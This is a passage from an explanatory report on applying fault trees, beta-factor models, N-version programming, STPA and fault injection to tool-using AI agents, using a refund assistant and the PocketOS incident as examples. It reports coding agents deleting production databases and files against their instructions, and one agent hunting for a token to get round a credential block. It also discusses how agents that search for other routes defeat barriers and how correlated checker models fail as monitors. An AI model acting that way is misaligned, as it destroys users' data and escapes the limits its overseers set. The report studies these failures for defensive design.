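If someone deletes the volume that holds both the database and its backup, the last term is 1 and the result is one in 100, the same as with no backup. This is the extreme case of a common-cause failure. When the sharing is only partial, engineers use a parameter called the beta factor. A backup on the same volume would still help if a faulty update garbled the data but left the volume intact, although Crane argues that such a copy protects against none of the failures that matter.

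An analyst checking whether two copies are independent also has to ask who can delete or block each one, as well as where it is stored. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). The fund had copies in more than one region and the deletion affected them all, but the fund recovered its data from a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took Railway offline.

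### Branches that the tree leaves out

The five-event tree describes one route to the loss. A tree for preventing the next incident needs an OR gate for the ways of destroying the data:

loss = data destroyed AND no current backup survives

data destroyed = volume deleted through the API OR database emptied from inside OR live system mistaken for a test copy OR other routes

Each route now has its own cut set, and a change that breaks one may not affect the others. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer had emptied a production database with a command and asked Railway for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS got. The reply called the cases "two very different scenarios". Railway's safeguards covered a deleted volume, but this volume still existed and held nothing useful. The new 48-hour delay does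 not help on this branch either. Point-in-time recovery can help, because it saves a continuous record of database changes to separate storage, according to Railway's documentation, and lets a customer restore the database to the moment before the command.

Later incidents add more branches to the tree. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with the test one in July 2026, and backups restored only part of the data. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in September despite instructions to change only a test copy. A directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, had blurred the boundary between the two. A team that had removed its stray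 tokens after reading about PocketOS would still have been exposed to this kind of confusion between test and real data.

Cross also describes a case from November in which Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor got the files back because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude could not reach them. In the redrawn tree, every cut set includes the lack of a surviving backup, so keeping a copy the agent can't reach is the only change that helps on every branch, including those nobody has thought of.

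A more basic difficulty with applying a fault tree to an agent is that an agent, unlike a stuck valve, may look for a way around an obstacle. In the PocketOS case, the agent responded to a credential mismatch by searching for a token. The tree lists "decision to delete" and "reachable token" as separate events, but the decision set off the search. An agent is more likely to find a token when it is searching for one than to come across one in ordinary work. If the invented 0.2 becomes 0.8 for an agent that is searching, the earlier product of 0.00015 rises to 0.0006.

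The same reasoning applies to the barriers. Suppose each route to production has a 90 per cent chance of being closed, independently of the others. An agent that tries one route has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. If it tries up to ten routes until it finds one open, the OR formula gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a well-behaved agent would stop and ask when blocked. But testing one route is not enough to score a barrier against an agent that searches for others, and omitting a branch is more serious than it would be for a machine that fails at random.

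### Adapting risk assessment to AI

Nuclear engineers also had to analyse rare accidents that could happen in many ways. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from one initial event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI systems. The paper addresses harm to society rather than the loss of one company's database, but its reasons for changing the method apply to both. An AI system can "actively generate novel failure paths" that are not in the diagram, and a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. The system's behaviour also changes with new versions. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic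 while running.

Their method makes several changes in response:

- Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge, access to the outside world and areas of impact, so that they don't consider only the dangers already in the news.
- They trace each path forwards from a property of the system and backwards from a harm. An analyst who had started only from "the agent edits code in staging" might never have reached the backups.
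- They estimate each step on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. In the paper's own simplified example, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance of misuse if it exists, and the chance of harm if misuse occurs.
- They place likelihoods in broad bands, mostly defined by powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each.
- When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest well-supported estimate.

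Conditional steps account directly for the searching agent, because assessors estimate how likely it is to find a token once it has decided to delete. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the estimates rely on judgement, that two teams may not reproduce each other's results, and that nobody can readily check a probability for an event that has never happened. Their examples could also anchor assessors to familiar risks. The tool, a spreadsheet, was still in early user testing when they published.

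*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and is more sceptical about the state of the field. It concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but several of its objections also apply to the PocketOS tree.

Most current models assume that events are independent, an assumption that has been described as "rarely justified". The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly with the number of events. The five events in the PocketOS tree form 10 pairs, and ten events would form 45. At least one of the PocketOS pairs, the decision and the token, is clearly related. An analyst could estimate every such link, but each estimate adds its own uncertainty, and a more detailed model may only look more accurate.

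They also object that most models describe a system at a single point in time. Railway changed its API within days of the incident, so a tree drawn on 24 April was out of date by the end of the month. Because any set of scenarios covers only part of what could happen, many of these models in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A team can use a lower bound to compare two safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough.

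Their last difficulty is less severe for deleted databases than for catastrophes. Nobody can check a forecast of AI-enabled catastrophe against past outcomes, because none have occurred, but agents have deleted production data several times in 2026 alone. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incidents, however, because no one publishes how many tasks agents with similar access completed without incident. Jackson and colleagues still favour building such models, partly because the work exposes assumptions before anyone enters a number. The PocketOS tree is an example of this benefit, since its most useful result, that four of the five conditions were already in place, required no probabilities.

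### Residual risk along a failure path

A proposal from July 2026 tries to turn each path into a score. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, describe a path as a sequence of layers, such as data, computing and timing, each with a type of failure, such as corruption or delay. They then calculate the risk that remains after safeguards:

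R = (F × Ri × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat arises, Ri is how reachable the system is, E is how easy the weakness is to exploit, S is how severe the final consequence is, and A is how far the damage spreads. K is the effectiveness of the safeguards, which Karim and colleagues define as the probability of catastrophe without safeguards divided by the probability with them. They calculate both probabilities with a Markov model, in which the system moves randomly between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic at specified rates.

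Karim and colleagues try the method on a warehouse robot and a bank's loan-processing agent. For the robot, K is 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe with safeguards is 0.506, which implies about 0.77 without them. For the bank agent, K is 1.339 and safeguards reduce the probability from about 0.30 to 0.22. The residual scores are roughly 2.6 million for the robot and 970,000 for the bank agent. Karim and colleagues say these scores, which are not sums of money, are useful only for comparison. The 5,000 simulated runs for each case injected faults into the Markov model, not into a working robot or bank agent, so they show how the formula behaves with the chosen inputs but not whether those inputs are right.

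The definition of K is the most useful part, because a team must state what a safeguard changes to calculate it. As an invented example, if Railway's 48-hour delay reduced the chance of permanent loss after a delete command from 1 to 0.05, K would be 20 and the score for that path would fall to a twentieth. But the result depends on the time window, which is 0.75 seconds in both published cases. In any window shorter than 48 hours, the delayed deletion cannot finish, so the probability of loss with the safeguard is zero and K is undefined because the formula divides by zero. An analyst would have to choose a window longer than the delay and include the chance that nobody notices in time.

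Karim and colleagues list other limits. They have not calibrated the inputs against operating data, they treat the five terms above the line as independent, and their composition theorem covers a single path, not several agents with overlapping safeguards. The threat model also assumes an attacker, and PocketOS had none. The restriction to one path is most awkward for an agent that searches for other routes. Closing the API route would raise K on that path and lower the path's score, but if the agent then tried a database command, F would rise on a path that the team had scored separately or never drawn.

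## Whether a second model counts as a backup

In the refund assistant, a wrong refund goes out only if the planning model proposes it and the checking model approves it. A fault tree would put these two events in one minimal cut set, which makes the checking model look like a backup. The amount of protection it adds depends on how often both models fail on the same request.

Under the car standard's rule for ASIL decomposition, engineers may split a safety requirement into two redundant ones and develop each part to a lower ASIL than the original. *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, counts A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Each minimal cut set takes the ASIL of its hazard, and the levels of its members must add up to at least that number. If an ASIL D hazard requires two failures, the parts can be B and B, or C and A. A part whose failure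 alone can cause the hazard must be developed to D.

According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), engineers use decomposition when a complex part cannot reach a high ASIL, when reaching it costs too much, or when the supplier did not follow ISO 26262. A language model bought from a vendor could easily meet all three conditions.

The rule applies only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, as Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, each redundant requirement keeps the original ASIL instead of getting a lower one. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who helped develop the standard, add in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that the method addresses systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and not random hardware failures. A model's tendency to misread dates is closer to a design mistake than to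 a random hardware failure. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies the same condition to learned components. It proposes using three or more components with different designs on sufficiently independent elements, though each may still need safety measures at the original ASIL.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Long before language models, software engineers tried to get this kind of redundancy through N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, adding versions makes a wrong majority much less likely.

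*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

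The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, but the results can differ in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on every case where the second did.

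Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and said only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-case test. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them.

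Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. About two thirds of the groups never failed. In the rest, at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same inputs, which caused 416 failures on average and at most 419.

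### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification might be unusual, so a broader test is more informative. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages. Each prompt was either a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, or a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, and the team discarded any that failed three basic tests.

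To measure correlation, they compared the failures that two programs share with the number expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, chance alone predicts F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures. The score is the excess over that number, divided by its standard deviation:

Z = (shared failures − F₁F₂/T) / standard deviation

Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. If their failures were independent, they would share 0.9 failures on average. If they fail the same three tests, the excess is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so Z, the excess divided by the standard deviation, is 3. A Z of zero would mean independence. The expected number of shared failures depends on how often each program fails, so two weak programs do not look correlated just because they both fail often.

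The average score on ordinary inputs was 2.04. Each problem had ten such tests, so the maximum score was 3. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39. Part of that increase arose because there were more edge tests, about 21 per problem, which raised the maximum to around 4.4.

Redundancy therefore gained little. Counting a group as correct only if its majority output passed every test for a problem, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were 0.43 and 0.44 of what independent failures would have produced, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 0.95. Nogueira and colleagues also compared groups that kept one factor the same with groups that mixed it:

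| Factor | Share of possible gain, three programs (same / mixed) | Share of possible gain, five programs (same / mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

Model choice mattered most because each model tends to repeat its own mistakes, whatever the language or prompt. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. On another, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same fault. They relied on the overall dimensions of a grid and ignored its layout. Programs that fail different tests can therefore share a fault that the score does not capture.

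Even a good mixture did not beat the best single model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The study left out the largest frontier models, so its exact figures may not hold for them. It also covers programs that all do the same job, whereas the checking model reviews a proposal that another model has already made.

### The same wrong answer

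When two programs both fail a test, comparing their outputs reveals the failure only if the outputs differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

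Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. But Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two models agree when both are wrong. Stronger models could fail together less often and still agree more often when both are wrong. The tasks also differed, so neither result settles what would happen with refunds.

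Kim and colleagues also used models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. For the same reason, a checking model can approve a wrong refund, and a model that scores fault injection runs can mark a wrong result as correct.

The newest evidence is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

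Majority voting was a clear improvement for anyone who couldn't tell which model was best, because the average model scored about 75 per cent. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which they present as a sign of what better aggregation might recover. But 15 models guessing at random among the four options would achieve 98.7 per cent by the same measure.

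### The planner and the checker

Engineers can include partial overlap in a fault tree with the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each component fails with probability p:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers failures that have separate causes and happen to coincide, and the second covers failures of both components from a shared cause. Suppose the planning model proposes a wrong refund on 5 per cent of requests, and the checking model would approve a wrong refund on 5 per cent. These rates and the values of β are invented.

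| β | Both fail (per cent) | Wrong refunds per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 256 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 500 |

When β is one half, the result is (0.5 × 0.05)² + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2.6 per cent, which is ten times the figure for independent failures. Shared causes account for almost all of it. The last row is like keeping a database and its backup on the same volume.

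The two models in the refund assistant share the customer's message, the order record and the policy passage, and an outdated passage misled both. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) discusses agents that vote on changes to computer infrastructure, and notes that such agents may also share training data, prompts, tools and providers. It argues that adding agents helps only if it measurably reduces the chance that many of them endorse the same wrong action.

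Models can also fail together with none of these in common, because some requests are hard. Suppose one request in ten is hard, and each model fails on half of the hard requests and none of the others. Each model then fails on 5 per cent of all requests, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, even if their failures on hard requests are independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) credits this insight to Eckhardt and Lee (1985). Buying the checking model from a different vendor would not make the hard requests easier.

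### Checks that share fewer causes

A correlated checker can still be worth having. In the example with β at one half, it stops almost half of the wrong refunds. The results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that a different model makes a better checker than a second copy of the planning model, and that some pairs are much better than others. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five.

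The shop can also have the agent stop when the two models disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. The harness could have both models calculate the refund separately and send the case to a member of staff if the amounts differ. This would catch errors that make the amounts differ, but not cases where both models give the same wrong amount.

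A check in ordinary code shares fewer causes of failure with the planning model than a second model does. The rule that rejects any refund above the item price does not use the policy passage or the customer's message, so an old policy or a hidden instruction cannot affect it. It still depends on the order record, and a wrong price there would cause errors in the rule and both models. Ghanem argues that the weakness of such tools is limited coverage, not a lack of independence. For example, stopping a refund of the correct price 40 days after delivery would require a separate rule.

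### Measuring independence

Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure how much a checker's failures depend on the component it checks. The ratio divides the checker's miss rate on that component's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker and the component tend to fail together.

For the refund assistant, staff could write 400 wrong proposals, collect another 400 that the planning model made by itself, and give both sets to the checking model. Collecting the second set would take about 8,000 requests at a 5 per cent error rate. If the checking model approved 20 of the first set and 205 of the second, the ratio would be 10.25, the value that the beta-factor example implies. By the logic of ASIL decomposition, the planning model would then have to meet the full requirement as if it had no checker.

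Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of fault, with confidence intervals, since a checker might be independent on amounts but not on dates. Such tests are feasible when failures are as common as 5 per cent. But Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

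The ratio describes a particular pair of models, so the shop has to measure it again whenever either one changes. Updates can make each model more accurate but still raise the chance that both fail together. If each model's error rate fell from 5 to 4 per cent but β rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of both failing would rise from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent. Testing each model's accuracy separately would not reveal the resulting increase in wrong refunds.

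## A control-loop hazard analysis of a tool-using agent

FMEA tables and most fault trees start from the failures of individual parts, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the main alternative to both, starts from how the parts control one another. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that accidents often happen even when every component does what its designers required, because the control of the whole system is inadequate.

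One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Very sensitive sensors on the legs detected the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. A less serious example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferry's motion triggered the devices, which worked as intended, and the cars had to be towed off.

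STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller (a person, program or organisation) sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses those actions using a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, diagrams the lander this way, with a process model that indicated "on the ground" while the spacecraft was still in the air. The method is common in aerospace and car engineering, partly because it covers both malfunctions and parts that work as designed but not well enough, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*.

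### Paying a refund, step by step

The handbook's method has four steps. Here they are applied to a single action of the refund assistant, paying a refund.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the shop, one loss might be paying out money it doesn't owe, and another might be a customer not receiving money they are owed. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The matching hazards are that the refunds on an item exceed what the policy allows (H1) and that a valid claim remains unpaid (H2). "The planning model misreads a date" is a possible cause of a hazard, and the handbook warns against listing causes as hazards.

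The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram showing which component controls what. The planning model sends the command "pay refund" with an order number and an amount, and the harness passes it to the refund tool if the checking model approves. The controlled process is the order's account, meaning what the customer has paid and what the shop has paid back. Feedback comes from the order record and the confirmation number. Because the harness can run several tasks at once, the diagram needs to show at least two planning models controlling the same account.

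An **unsafe control action** is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas say the four types in the table are provably complete.

| Type | "Pay refund" in the refund assistant | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The kettle arrived broken, the customer claimed in time, and no command follows | H2 |
| Wrongly given | The shop has already refunded the item, the claim is too late, or the amount is above the item price | H1 |
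| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The command goes out before the order record arrives, or weeks after the claim | H1, H2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because a single payment has no duration | None |

The analyst must state the context, because the same $48 payment can be correct for one order and a mistake for another. The analyst also keeps an entry in the table even if a safeguard already exists. The checking model might stop a late claim, but in STPA the analyst assumes the worst case, in which it doesn't.

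The analyst then works backwards to write **causal scenarios**, which explain how each unsafe action could occur. Suppose a customer reports the broken kettle by email and again in the chat window, and two tasks start within seconds of each other. Each task reads the order record, which correctly shows no earlier refund. Each planning model proposes a $48 refund, both proposals pass the check, and the refund tool makes both payments. The shop has refunded $96 for a $48 kettle, although no component has failed. The second task's information was correct when it read the record but out of date by the time the harness paid.

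Inverting the unsafe actions gives constraints. Two of them are precise enough for the harness to enforce:

1. The harness must not pay a refund if this would bring the total for the item, including payments still in progress, above the item price. It must check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step, so that two tasks cannot both pass.
2. Within ten minutes of an approval, the harness must either have a confirmation number or pass the case to a member of staff.

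The constraints also work together when a confirmation gets lost. The first payment still counts as in progress, so the harness cannot pay again, and a person takes over after ten minutes. But neither constraint helps a customer whose valid claim the planning model rejects, because a rejection produces no approval or tool call for the harness to act on.

### From a leaked appointment to rules on tool calls

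*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. In the paper's example, there is no attacker and each tool works correctly. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email about the change reveals the appointment to colleagues.

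Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA loosely. They identify the people affected, ask what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss and decide which losses are worth preventing. They don't draw a control structure or tabulate unsafe control actions. Two of the losses lead to requirements, which they refine into rules that a program can check.

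| Loss | Requirement | Rule on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| The user's private information leaks | Notification emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to non-attendees; no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| Attendees learn of a change too late | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees | One email to every attendee must directly follow each update |

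A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply four lists. A blocklist stops forbidden data flows, and a "mustlist" requires certain calls, such as the notification emails. An allowlist lets safe calls through without asking the user, and a confirmation list sends doubtful ones to the user. The interceptor can apply the privacy rule only if the data are labelled. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. The interceptor could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

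The phrase "anything derived from them" is the difficult part because a sentence such as "I have to see a doctor" leaks the appointment without repeating a word of its title. If a conservative policy blocked all emails after the agent had listed the user's events, the agent could not move a meeting without breaking one rule or the other, since it has to list events to find a scheduling conflict and the second rule requires an email after every change. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid the conflict between the rules if the program can tell which events are unrelated.

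They tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching for violations of its rules. The search covered all sequences of steps up to a fixed bound. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks of private data into emails. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. The rules and confirmation steps still allowed harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants.

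This shows that the rules are consistent and block the modelled leaks, within that bound. Doshi and colleagues used no language model or real calendar. They leave the intercepting program to future work, along with tests of how many risky interactions the process finds and how often it interrupts users. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a calendar tool labels the appointment "public", the rule lets it through. They expect labels on a company's own tools to be trustworthy, but say an open market would need a further safeguard, such as certification.

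### What an FMEA of the same refund would find

The FMEA table for the refund assistant already has a row for a double payment caused by a retry after a lost confirmation. Two simultaneous tasks can also cause a double payment, but an analyst who asks how each component can fail has no obvious reason to think of that case. For this reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) does not use FMEA or fault trees in its analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company.

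The difference between FMEA and STPA is smaller than it sounds. A team that thinks of the two tasks can add a row for them to an FMEA, and an FMEA of the Mars lander could well have included "sensor signals touchdown in flight". The closed list of output failures (missing, unwanted, wrong or mistimed) also resembles STPA's four types. STPA mainly adds a requirement to state the context and a diagram that shows when two controllers share a process. FMEA adds scores, which help a team decide what to fix first.

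Leveson and Thomas claim that, in all the comparisons made, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other studies have found more mixed results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were common to both, so each method missed some that the other found. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people using STPA were on average 12 per cent more effective than those using FMEA and 21 per cent more effective than those using fault trees, but they took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group. A team with enough time has good reason to use both STPA and FMEA.

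### Objections to the method

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas consider this correct because failure probabilities assume random events, and the behavior of software and people is not random. The shop can still rank unsafe actions by the losses they lead to. But paying a claim made after the deadline and paying a valid claim twice lead to the same loss, and STPA provides no basis for addressing the more frequent one first.

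The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. If the analyst had drawn a single planning model above the order account, the double payment would have been easy to miss. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which open such judgements to review but don't eliminate them. A reviewer who checks the diagram still has to notice what is missing from it.

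The process model is the most serious difficulty in applying this analysis to agents. In the handbook's aircraft braking example, the analyst can list each item in the controller's process model with its feedback. For "aircraft landed", the feedback comes from switches that detect weight on the wheels. The planning model has no such list, so an analyst can read the delivery date the model received but cannot tell from the design whether the model will count the days correctly.

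According to the handbook, a process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late, missing, never part of the design, or correct but misread or ignored. In an agent, most of these problems can be found in logs and design documents. Finding out what feedback the language model misreads requires testing, and the results may not hold for the next version. This is a good reason to place constraints in the harness, where the record of payments is explicit.

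*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also covers the development process and the finer workings of the learned component. In the paper's comparison, ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA gave fuller results but took longer and was more complex.

### When a language model does the analysis

Even ordinary STPA can take a lot of work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Language models can draft these, but two earlier studies that the paper cites found that at most about half of the models' output was correct.

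In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) leave less of the structure to the model. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a type. But the model also generates the control structure, and any controller it leaves out gets no slots.

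The number of unsafe control actions listed depended heavily on the model. On three conventional systems (emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A full set of slots can also be misleading. The tool recorded eight truncated answers from DeepSeek-V3 as "not applicable", though it logged the reason.

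Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, a step they call meta-STPA. The hazards included unlogged model calls, reports sent out with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis. They derived eight principles for governing the tool from this analysis, alongside 21 for the analyses it writes. They then had models analyse the tool and searched the results for keywords matching each principle. A strong pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight governance principles. A weaker pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, covered 12 analysis principles and three governance principles.

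Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the model's ability is the limiting factor. The gap between the pairs supports this, but the scores are a poor measure of how good an analysis is. Both pairs were given the principles in their instructions, so the scores don't show whether they could find them unaided. The weaker pair covered more of the eight principles when its instructions left them out, an average of 4.7 over three runs compared with 3.0 when they were included. A longer description of the same tool, with no new components, raised that pair's score from three to eight. An earlier run had suggested that fuller instructions increased coverage, but they report that this did not replicate.

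The 21 analysis principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. But no safety engineers have independently scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 183 unsafe control actions Claude Sonnet 4 identified are real problems, or which real problems every model missed.

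If the shop used its planning model as the analyst, the hazard analysis could omit threats that the model also fails to recognise when it handles refunds, such as a hidden instruction. A human reviewer could start with the control structure and the slots marked "not applicable", where omissions are easiest to overlook.

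## Injecting tool faults drawn from real bug reports

Engineers have to choose which faults to inject, and their own list may be as incomplete as an FMEA table. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) took their mix of faults from public bug reports instead. They injected this mix into agents built on two sizes of the same model, partly to test whether a larger model handles broken tools better.

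### A proxy between the agent and its tools

Iannillo and colleagues' software, MCP-Injector, works on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, the harness sends a tool's name and arguments to a server, which returns a result or an error. They call this exchange the tool-call boundary and inject faults only there. A crashed database and a mistyped address look the same at the boundary if both produce the same error message, so the engineers can inject that message without changing the agent or the tools. The experiment leaves out attacks and faults inside the model.

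MCP-Injector is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the real server. It handles every call in four stages:

1. **Observe.** The proxy reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
2. **Decide.** It selects a fault, or none, using the fault model, a seeded random number generator and a record of any fault already in progress.
3. **Act.** It forwards the call and alters the result, delays the call, or returns an error without contacting the server.
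4. **Record.** It writes what it did to a log.

The six ways to cause a fault are called operators. The table applies each operator to the refund assistant's order lookup, using invented values, and gives its share of the fault model.

| Operator | What it does | Lookup of the $48 kettle | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Changes one character in a few words | Price reads $43 | 1.4 |
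| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values of the same type | Price reads $917 and the date is wrong | 13.7 |
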